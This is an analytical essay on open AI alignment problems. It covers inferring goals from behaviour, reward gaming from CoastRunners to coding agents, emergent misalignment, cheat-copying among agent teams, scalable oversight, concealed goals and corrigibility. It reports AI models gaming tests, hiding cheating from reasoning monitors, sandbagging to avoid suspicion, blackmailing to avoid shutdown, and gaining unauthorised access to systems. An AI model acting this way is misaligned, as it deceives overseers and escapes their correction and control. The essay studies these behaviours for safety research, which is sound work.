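In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to the burning-building essay, saying that its example was not about AI and that its point was how much information human values contain. One reader, in a review of Barnett's post, called this denial implausible. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so the story can't show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand a request. But Yudkowsky also discusses in the essay which genies are safe, and that part seems at least partly about AI.

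The outcome differed most from the older texts in its timing. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected this ability to arrive only just before human-level AI, too late to be of use. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Instead, models came to understand English while developers could still correct and retrain them, which makes the problem easier than the older texts implied.

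### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

One way to teach a machine what people value is to let it watch them and infer their goals. The Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, gave the example of an AI that sees a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby. She may have wanted to save the baby, but she may also have been cold or wanted exercise. The hope was that watching many people in many situations would rule out the wrong explanations.

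Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching isn't enough. They split a person into a goal and a "planner", which covers everything that turns the goal into action, including mistakes and biases. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. Two explanations fit equally well:

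| What Alice wants | How she judges the hands | What she concludes | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win money | By the cards | She will probably win | Calls |
| To let Bob win, because she is attracted to him | By Bob's confidence | She will probably lose | Calls |

Seeing Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards would seem to settle it, but only for someone who assumes that she then acts sensibly. Without any assumption about the planner, every goal fits every possible pattern of behaviour. Write R for the goal, p for the planner and p(R) for the resulting behaviour. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any goal what p would do with the reverse of that goal. Then

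−p(−R) = p(R)

So a person who pursues R fairly competently behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is just as bad at getting it.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and planner. By that measure the two opposite explanations are about equally simple, because reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra instructions. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, such as that people have no goals, or that they want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any explanation has to contain in some form.

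A realistic explanation needs more because it has to include the strength of each human bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this last step but did not prove it. They concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake, and cannot get them from observation alone.

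Language models make good guesses about what people want despite the theorem, partly because they learn from text in which people state their goals, regret their mistakes and explain each other's behaviour. The theorem still applies, because speaking and writing are behaviour too, and inferring goals from them requires assuming that people usually mean what they say. But users share that assumption, and developers make it when they choose what to reward, so training supplies it. The theorem's measure of simplicity may also poorly reflect what neural networks learn easily.

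It applies more directly to working out a model's own goals. A model that behaves well may want to help, or it may want high ratings and have learned that helping earns them. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them. Nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether it did. Armstrong and Mindermann thought that examining Alice's decision procedure might reveal her goal, provided the observer knew what its parts stood for. Researchers can look inside a model far more easily than inside a person, but they have the same difficulty interpreting what they find.

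### Values under pressure

Vojta Kovarik, who took part in the same discussion, thought that current models did care about people's preferences, but that it was hard to make powerful systems care robustly, so that they still behave well in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. Kovarik said it would be encouraging if developers made a model that nobody could trick into misbehaving, without relying on separate filters. They have not yet done so.

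A model's judgement of outcomes may be right on nearly every case a person would think of, but a system that searches millions of plans for the highest-scoring one may still find a case where the judgement is wrong, much as attackers did with Go programs. Doing as well as an ordinary person on typical dilemmas is average-case success, while the problem in the burning-building story requires something much closer to worst-case success.

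Conitzer raises a different difficulty, which is that a superintelligent AI would have options that no human has imagined and that fit human concepts badly. Nobody can give a direct example, but there is a rough parallel in medicine. Before ventilators, doctors seldom had to ask whether a patient with a beating heart and no brain activity was dead. When the question became common, the existing concept of death did not settle it, so people had to decide whether to count such patients as dead.

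Some researchers have nevertheless become much less worried. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks that training on human text gives models a fairly good understanding of human values and that developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

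Garriga-Alonso's point about repeated attempts is directly relevant to the old argument that one badly worded wish would be fatal. The point depends on developers noticing failures while they can still correct them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models far exceed human ability, and Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic consider that case untested.

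### Three different outcomes

The knowledge problem went away without anyone writing human values down or finding a compact definition of them. Developers no longer need either to build a system that judges ordinary cases about as well as most people do.

The problem of direction has returned in a new form. Language models rarely take requests as literally as Mickey's broom did, but they sometimes act against instructions they could explain correctly, as Replit's agent did when it deleted Lemkin's database. Training can also reward something slightly different from what its designers wanted, so the old problem of an incomplete goal now arises in the training score rather than in the programmer's code.

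The pressure problem is still open. No one has built a system powerful enough to test it fully, so current models' success on everyday requests is only weak evidence about it.

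## Reward gaming: an alignment obstacle that has persisted as models improved

Developers who can't write down what people value can still score a model's attempts at a task, and training then strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the measure used in training or grading without doing what the measure was meant to track. Small game-playing programs did this, and some of the most capable models of 2026 do it too. Researchers disagree about whether it is many separate bugs or a basic flaw in training by score.

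### From a racing boat to a coding agent

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the lab trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

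That agent knew nothing about races. OpenAI suggested that copying human players, a little human feedback or practice on many similar games might give it the common sense it lacked. Language models now have that common sense, but some still game scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks in 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model made intermediate submissions containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

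### What choosing the highest scores selects

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points. If an answer scores 40 points above average, the best guess is that quality and error each contributed 20, because both vary by the same amount.

The scores themselves have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 points. The top 1% of a bell curve averages about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who keeps the top 1% of answers sees a gain of

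2.67 × 14.1 ≈ 37.7 points

of which half, about 18.8 points, is real. Under these assumptions stricter selection always brings more real quality, though only half as much as the scores suggest.

Extreme errors change this. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 also contains an exploit that adds 100 points and has nothing to do with quality. The developer keeps every attempt that scores above some bar:

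| Bar (points above average) | Exploits among the attempts kept | Average real gain (points) | Real gain if there were no exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 30% | 15.5 | 22.1 |
| 60 | 99% | 0.4 | 31.5 |

Raising the bar from 20 to 40 still helps, but at 60 hardly any honest attempts get through and the real gain almost disappears. If errors remain much more common than quality differences of the same size, however large, the gain shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter. But a developer who finds the exploit and corrects the grader recovers the results in the last column.

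Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a more general result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They called a pair of measures unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. Across all possible behaviours, including partly random ones, two genuinely different measures are unhackable only if one of them gives every behaviour the same score. So no useful stand-in for the designers' goal is completely safe. As with Gold's theorem, the result depends on considering all possible behaviours. If an agent can choose only from a finite list, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find an exploit.

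### From gaming tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to game rewards on programming tests can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations too. They told a model about ways to cheat on the tests, either in its prompt or in documents they trained it on, and then rewarded it for passing tests where cheating was possible. For example, the model could end the program before the tests ran, with a code that signals success, or alter the test report to show a pass.

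When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to break rules in general, while cheating with permission does not.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the results on four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that most of the models learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the most misaligned models framed a colleague in 65% of trials testing for this, but interfered with a monitoring system in only 4%. Changing the prompt also gave unclear results. On those two tests, models whose prompts had permitted cheating misbehaved most.

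The open models were smaller than Anthropic's and had only three tricks to learn, which they could have memorised. So the replication doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour depends on details nobody has yet identified. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such misbehaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts.

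### How training can strengthen a habit nobody rewarded

A habit can become more common in training without earning any reward itself, so long as it tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where attempts influence the next version of a model in proportion to their reward, it is

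change in how common the habit is = covariance of reward and habit ÷ average reward

Suppose that in 20% of its attempts, a model thinks about what its grader will check. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%. The average reward is 0.52, and the covariance between the habit and the reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. Dividing the covariance by the average reward shows that one round of training raises the share of attempts with the habit by about 3 points, to 23%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 61% after ten rounds. The equation also implies that training cannot strengthen a habit the model never shows.

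Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, describes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly every task, while a trick that fools one test helps only on tasks that use that test. An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, had led to the same hypothesis.

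This is awkward for developers, because more varied data made models less brittle. The same data may also remove narrow tricks while strengthening the general habit behind them. However, the framework is only days old, and a correct account of how traits spread would also help developers prevent that spread.

### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't show whether a model's goal is to help or to get high scores. Højmark and colleagues got around this by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

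Researchers started with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one harmless coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy used the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was favouring the grader over users. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because models can recognise such a test. One model's output stated that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

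Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the invented documents set users against the company's leadership, with no grader involved, the preference changed much less. The researchers also tried a choice with moral weight, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the job:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
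|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Testers who saw only the 9% figure would have wrongly concluded that the late version was more honest.

The increase was weak or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no increase when it tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe any product that people used.

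### Agents that copy a cheat

Models increasingly work in teams, where one agent can copy another's exploit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Most of the problems included one faulty test that required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

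Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Later experiments put teammates' cheats in a shared record, labelled as accepted:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
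|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The example probably made cheating seem acceptable and showed agents how to do it.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. That doesn't show that Claude models generally resist copying, because in another 2026 study, Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

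Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an honest agent could never pass all the tests. But real projects also contain impossible tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of which it had accidentally made impossible. Many of the agents looked for a way to cheat, and Redwood Research reports that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies wasn't part of their assignment. It is less clear how much they influenced each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find their shared message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat.

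### Can the fixes keep up?

People who see reward gaming as an engineering problem can point out that developers know how to fix each of these exploits, by moving the boat's targets, correcting the faulty test or keeping the real tests where agents cannot read them. Simple measures also helped in Vaid's teams. A warning from an honest teammate cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the record did not label the cheat as accepted.

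Rates of reward gaming on known tests have also fallen, at least at some companies. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks prone to them. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger expects developers to manage this part of the problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he wrote that if alignment required only training away easily detected misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, it would be about as hard as inventing the steam engine. Anthropic's result shows that improvement is possible, though METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that it is not universal.

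The opposing view is that better optimisers find subtler exploits, and that developers can fix only the exploits their graders can detect. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. The grader blocked four commands that agents could use to cheat. One agent found a fifth, which let it redefine the symbols in a theorem and make an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing the theorem's text. The agents soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The fifth command is easy to block, but the designers had presumably thought that blocking four was enough.

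Training against detected cheating can also teach a model to hide it. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read an agent's written reasoning and spot plans to cheat. When they made the second model's verdict part of the reward and trained the agent heavily on it, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. Anthropic's Claude Mythos hid its cheating more crudely. After obtaining a task's answers without permission, it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

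Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, takes the second view. Forbes Australia reported that Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The experiments give more support to the claim about gaming than to the forecast. They show that models cheat, copy cheats and sometimes conceal them, but a takeover would also require models to pursue reward, or something else, against determined human resistance. Christiano's three-year timeline will be easy to check, though experts have been bad at predicting when things will happen.

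### Exploits that people can and cannot detect

Where people can detect an exploit, reward gaming has behaved like an engineering problem that nobody has fully solved. Developers remove particular tricks, but recognisably similar ones have appeared in later systems several times since the boat-racing example. The newer cases are more worrying in one respect, because the agents often understand that they are breaking the rules.

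There is hardly any record of exploits that people cannot detect, and a falling rate of detected cheating is weak evidence about them. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of attempts and graders can detect four fifths of it. If training removes 90% of the detectable cheating and none of the rest, the measured rate falls from 8% to 0.8%, while the true rate falls only from 10% to 2.8%. More than two thirds of the remaining cheating is then undetectable to the graders.

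Hubinger thinks this harder problem has barely begun, since people can still check most of what current models do. Progress on it depends on scalable oversight, which means finding ways to judge work that people can no longer check themselves.

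## Open alignment problems put to the same tests

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph headed "How Hard Is AI Safety?" Its horizontal axis ran from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P versus NP" to "impossible". Three curves showed how differently people spread their expectations across these levels. Olah's colleague Evan Hubinger reproduced the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, and researchers still use its labels when they argue about alignment.

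### What the labels measure

The labels look like a scale of effort. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment, checked this by asking language models for rough estimates of the labour behind each one, and published them in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026):

| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 1700–1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 |
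| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | since 1971 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | since 2001 |

Dearnaley guesses that settling P versus NP would take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, about the same as steam-engine safety and a tiny fraction of Apollo. So Olah's scale measures labour only as far as Apollo. Beyond that, it measures how much a problem needs a new idea, which money can't reliably buy. The scale therefore mixes hard work, new ideas and impossibility, as people often do when they call an obstacle deep.

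The estimates are very rough. Dearnaley counted only safety work for steam engines but all of rocketry for Apollo, because nobody could separate the safety work from the rest. Part of the hundredfold gap comes from that choice. Boiler inspectors account for more than half of the steam-engine total. For alignment, the language models gave different figures, and Dearnaley kept the lowest and highest.

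Dearnaley then asked how far the other projects had got after the same amount of work. After 3,600 person-years, steam-engine safety had reached about 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and physicists knew the first two laws of thermodynamics. Rocketry had reached 1945 and the V-2. Dearnaley thinks alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than rocketry, and perhaps 10–20% done. If people have put in about 10,000 person-years so far, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000.

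That comparison assumes that most of the work so far will still be useful for much more capable systems. People who think alignment is nearly as hard as P versus NP disagree, because they think it depends on some abstract advance that few people are working on or that nobody has thought of. Dearnaley finds this a little implausible, because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and fixing faults one at a time. But the steam engine doesn't fit that view well, since making it safe also took a new branch of physics.

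Even a steam-engine problem can be fatal. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam pumps had not needed, and by some accounts it ran into a wall. Brakes required no new science, and later builders could add them because they had survived the first crash. Suppose advanced AI has 20 faults, all easy to fix once someone has seen them, and each has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster the first time it appears. The chance of getting through all 20 is

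0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

These numbers are invented, but they show why a problem that is "merely engineering" can still be unsafe. Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, thinks aligned AI is possible, but he also thinks companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to meet the standards set for nuclear reactors.

### Whether the hard part has arrived

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger wrote that most current models were pretty well aligned, but that the evidence did not rule out an Apollo-sized problem. People could still check what models did. The misbehaving models that researchers had found were also easy to catch, often because they wrote their plans down in their reasoning. In early 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, with the chance that each would be catastrophic:

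| Route to misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, on a large enough scale, gives a model goals of its own | 5–10% |
| Reward training brings out a bad character that the model learned from text | 10–15% |
| Reward training on long real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power and resources | 20–25% |

By November 2025 he had lowered the first figure to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text had remained predictors as they grew. If the three routes were independent, the midpoints of their ranges would give about a one in three chance that at least one is catastrophic, using the newer range for the first.

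The second route could become more dangerous as models improve. A weak model can only imitate a scheming superintelligence poorly, so training tends to discard that character, but a stronger model might play it well enough to earn high scores. The third route depends on tasks such as running a business for months, where money and influence help with almost any goal. An agent with long-term goals would also have a reason to behave well in training, so that nobody changes those goals. Training could then no longer correct them, because the agent's behaviour would already earn top scores.

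Some researchers reply that the evidence is already more encouraging than this. Older theories led people to expect that highly capable AI would pursue a single goal ruthlessly, but language models behave more like the many people whose writing they learned from. That is a good argument against the first route, and Hubinger's lower figure reflects it. It is a weaker argument against the third, because developers had done little training on long real-world tasks when Hubinger wrote.

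Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike described becoming nervous in early 2025, when models given a lot of reward training cheated on tests and lied. Anthropic's main measure of alignment is an automated audit, in which one model puts the model under test into difficult situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model grades the result. Scores improved a lot between May and November 2025, including for models from OpenAI and Google. Leike concluded that fairly simple training could correct such misbehaviour, but that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced.

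Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that an AI's good behaviour while people can still overpower it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they can't. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he imagined testing whether Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob might behave well while his neighbours can still beat him up or take the job away. Commanding an army would give him options he never had in the town, and only a good theory of Bob's mind could predict what he would do with them. Soares also pointed out that Newton's mechanics passed a huge number of tests but fails near the speed of light, and that the only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

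Soares and Yudkowsky later made this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A passage from the book's online resources, quoted in the discussion of a review by Boaz Barak, divides time into "Before" and "After" an AI is powerful enough to kill its developers. The developers have to align the AI before that point, and the alignment has to hold afterwards, under conditions nobody could test.

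Barak, a computer scientist, answered in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold after which everything is lost. He added that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked. Garriga-Alonso, who expects current methods to be enough, also doubts there is such a threshold, because he thinks new models cost too much and improve too smoothly for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage.

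Gradual progress does not completely remove Soares's worry. If Bob's forces grow by one soldier a week, there is still a first week in which he could defeat the police. But gradual growth makes it more likely that a less capable system will make an attempt and fail first. A participant in the discussion of Barak's review accepted that an AI with a 10% chance of success might make an early attempt, but did not think this would make the later situation any less new. Barak's view implies that serious failures will appear in small versions first, so the two sides would expect different things from the next few years.

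### The tests applied

Three of the seven tests give the same answer for every problem in this section. The proof test gives no verdict, because the theorems about inferring goals from behaviour and about unhackable measures assume conditions that real systems don't meet. The restatement test gives "stays", because people can describe each problem without mentioning AI. Scalable oversight, for example, resembles a manager's difficulty in judging an expert's work. The return test also gives "stays", although the complaints about concealed goals and resistance to correction were mostly theoretical until recently.

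The other four tests separate the problems better. Corrigibility means accepting correction, retraining or shutdown. The last row covers only reward gaming that people can detect, because the rest depends on scalable oversight.

| Problem | Record | Checking | Worst case | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Stays: hardly any examples of people correctly judging work beyond them | Stays: no known right answers | ? Depends on whether the system is trying to mislead | ? Progress on some tasks, little on others |
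| Generalisation of alignment training | Goes: people have written a great deal about why they act well | ? Researchers can stage some situations but not all | Stays: one rare lapse could be disastrous | Goes: audit scores have improved |
| Detecting concealed goals | Stays: the best-understood examples are ones researchers planted | Stays: finding nothing proves little | Stays: the model may avoid detection | Stays: newer models reveal less of their reasoning |
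| Corrigibility | ? Much about giving up power, little about agreeing to have one's values changed | ? Easy to stage, but models may recognise the test | Stays: it matters most when the model disagrees most | ? Fewer attempts to avoid shutdown, little other evidence |
| Side effects | Goes: everyday writing shows what people want left alone | ? Damage is often visible, but nobody can list all of it beforehand | Goes: most tasks need only ordinary care | ? Better judgement, but more power to do harm |
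| Prompt injection | Stays: the next attack isn't in the record | Stays: testers can't try every attack | Stays: attackers choose the input | ? Rates are falling, but not reliably with ability |
| Detectable reward gaming | Goes: plenty of examples of honest work and of cheating | Goes: people can tell when it happens | ? Depends on how much harm one exploit can do | ? Down at some companies |

The Record and Checking tests agreed in seven of the historical cases and were right every time. They also agree on four open alignment problems, predicting that detectable reward gaming will go away and that scalable oversight, concealed goals and prompt injection will remain problems.

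Agreement in seven out of seven cases is weaker support than it seems, because five of the seven were on "goes". Of the two on "stays", one was about resisting an opponent, an earlier form of the prompt injection problem. The other was about whether words mean anything to a machine, which no performance could settle. Neither is much like judging superhuman work. The prediction about reward gaming has better support, but the problem kept coming back over ten years, which counts against the prediction.

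The more recent trouble with side effects is what models are willing to do. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

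### Judging work that people cannot check

A grader can correct a model only after noticing a mistake. If a model designs a drug or a computer chip that its graders don't understand, they may reward a subtle error or penalize a good idea. The main proposals use AI to extend human judgement, for example by having one model look for flaws in another's work or having less capable but trusted models monitor a more capable one.

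Researchers can practise on problems where they know the answers. They take a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor, use its imperfect answers to train a stronger model, and measure how much of the difference between the two survives:

share of the gap recovered = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model gets 90% right after training on correct answers, the gap between them is 30 points. A strong model that gets 80% right after training on the weak model's answers outperforms the weak model by 20 points, so it has recovered two thirds of the gap.

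Leike cites this measure as evidence that progress on scalable oversight can be measured, which would change the Checking verdict in the table to "goes". But the measure works only because the researchers have the correct answers, which they won't have for the work that worries people. The practice model also isn't trying to exploit its supervisor's mistakes. A measurable stand-in is helpful, but success on it doesn't show that the real problem can be solved.

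Results so far are mixed. Leike reported little progress during 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no clear standard of success. His team's best guess was that reasoning did not help with the fuzzy tasks for which they had human ratings. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

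Researchers also disagree about whether models have already advanced beyond what humans can check. Hubinger and Leike thought they had not, but in March 2026 Barak argued in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models had arguably passed the point where human supervision was enough, and that alignment had kept improving anyway. Barak reasoned that developers can use models to monitor each other because models show little sign of scheming or colluding. Vaid's experiments give this some support, since an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, although people had already defined the kind of cheat it was looking for. This method would fail if models began to collude, which is when developers would need it most.

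Leike thinks people can avoid the hardest version of the problem, aligning a superintelligence themselves, by building a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest. Human experts could check that system's work, so the obstacle would be easier under the Checking test. As with McCarthy's claims about chess, the verdict depends on which version of the problem researchers judge.

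### Whether good behaviour carries over

Alignment training can cover only a small share of the situations a model will meet. Anthropic trained Claude 4 in good behaviour mostly on conversations, and found that it sometimes misbehaved badly when acting as an agent with tools. In one test with a fictional scenario, models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of correcting this. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of example answers and measured how often it misbehaved in tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

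| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last set resembled the tests least, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. It still matched the best of the other sets with about one twenty-eighth of the material, and it did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

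Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the test scores without making the model much better in other situations. This is a serious practical problem because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the fault in place.

These results suggest that the engineering approach is working, because each improvement came from more and better data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with older and smaller models and don't fully understand why the best methods succeed. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from gaming rewards in training that encourages it.

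Seven months later another Anthropic researcher gave a less encouraging account. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious data worked badly. But Lindsey's account means that a company can't assume a method has worked widely just because it worked in the cases someone checked.

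Finding out which training examples cause a behaviour is also hard. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on example answers written by another model. It had picked up odd behaviours, including blackmail in the same kind of fictional test and confusion about dates. Removing the relevant examples did not get rid of these two behaviours, but having a different model answer the same questions did. Engels and Nanda still do not know what in the remaining data transfers the behaviours.

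Developers seem to lack a theory here. They have tried many methods and found some that often work, but they can't say in advance which will. Apollo Research's framework for how traits spread in training is an early attempt at such a theory. But developers built language models without a theory, so the lack of one here doesn't prove that they need it.

### Concealed goals and corrigibility

Testers can't establish a model's goals from its behaviour alone, so many researchers have hoped to read them from the network itself. The two best-known teams working on this have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems where it could measure progress. A year later Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand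 networks fully towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

Both teams had strong researchers and years to work, so their change of course is some evidence that complete understanding faces a deep obstacle. It is weaker evidence that detecting concealed goals does, because detection may not require complete understanding, just as a lie detector would be useful even if nobody understood the rest of the brain.

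Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This obstacle gets worse as models become more capable. Hubinger hopes that methods that look inside the network will not have the same problem. A more capable model may be better at behaving well while people watch, but it is not clear that it will be better at hiding its intentions from someone who can inspect its internal activity.

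A simple calculation shows one reason corrigibility is hard. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone shuts it down. It gains by preventing the shutdown. If its designers offer 12 points for being shut down, it gains by provoking a shutdown. Offering exactly 10 makes it indifferent, so it has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to keep the off switch working or to build one into any system it creates.

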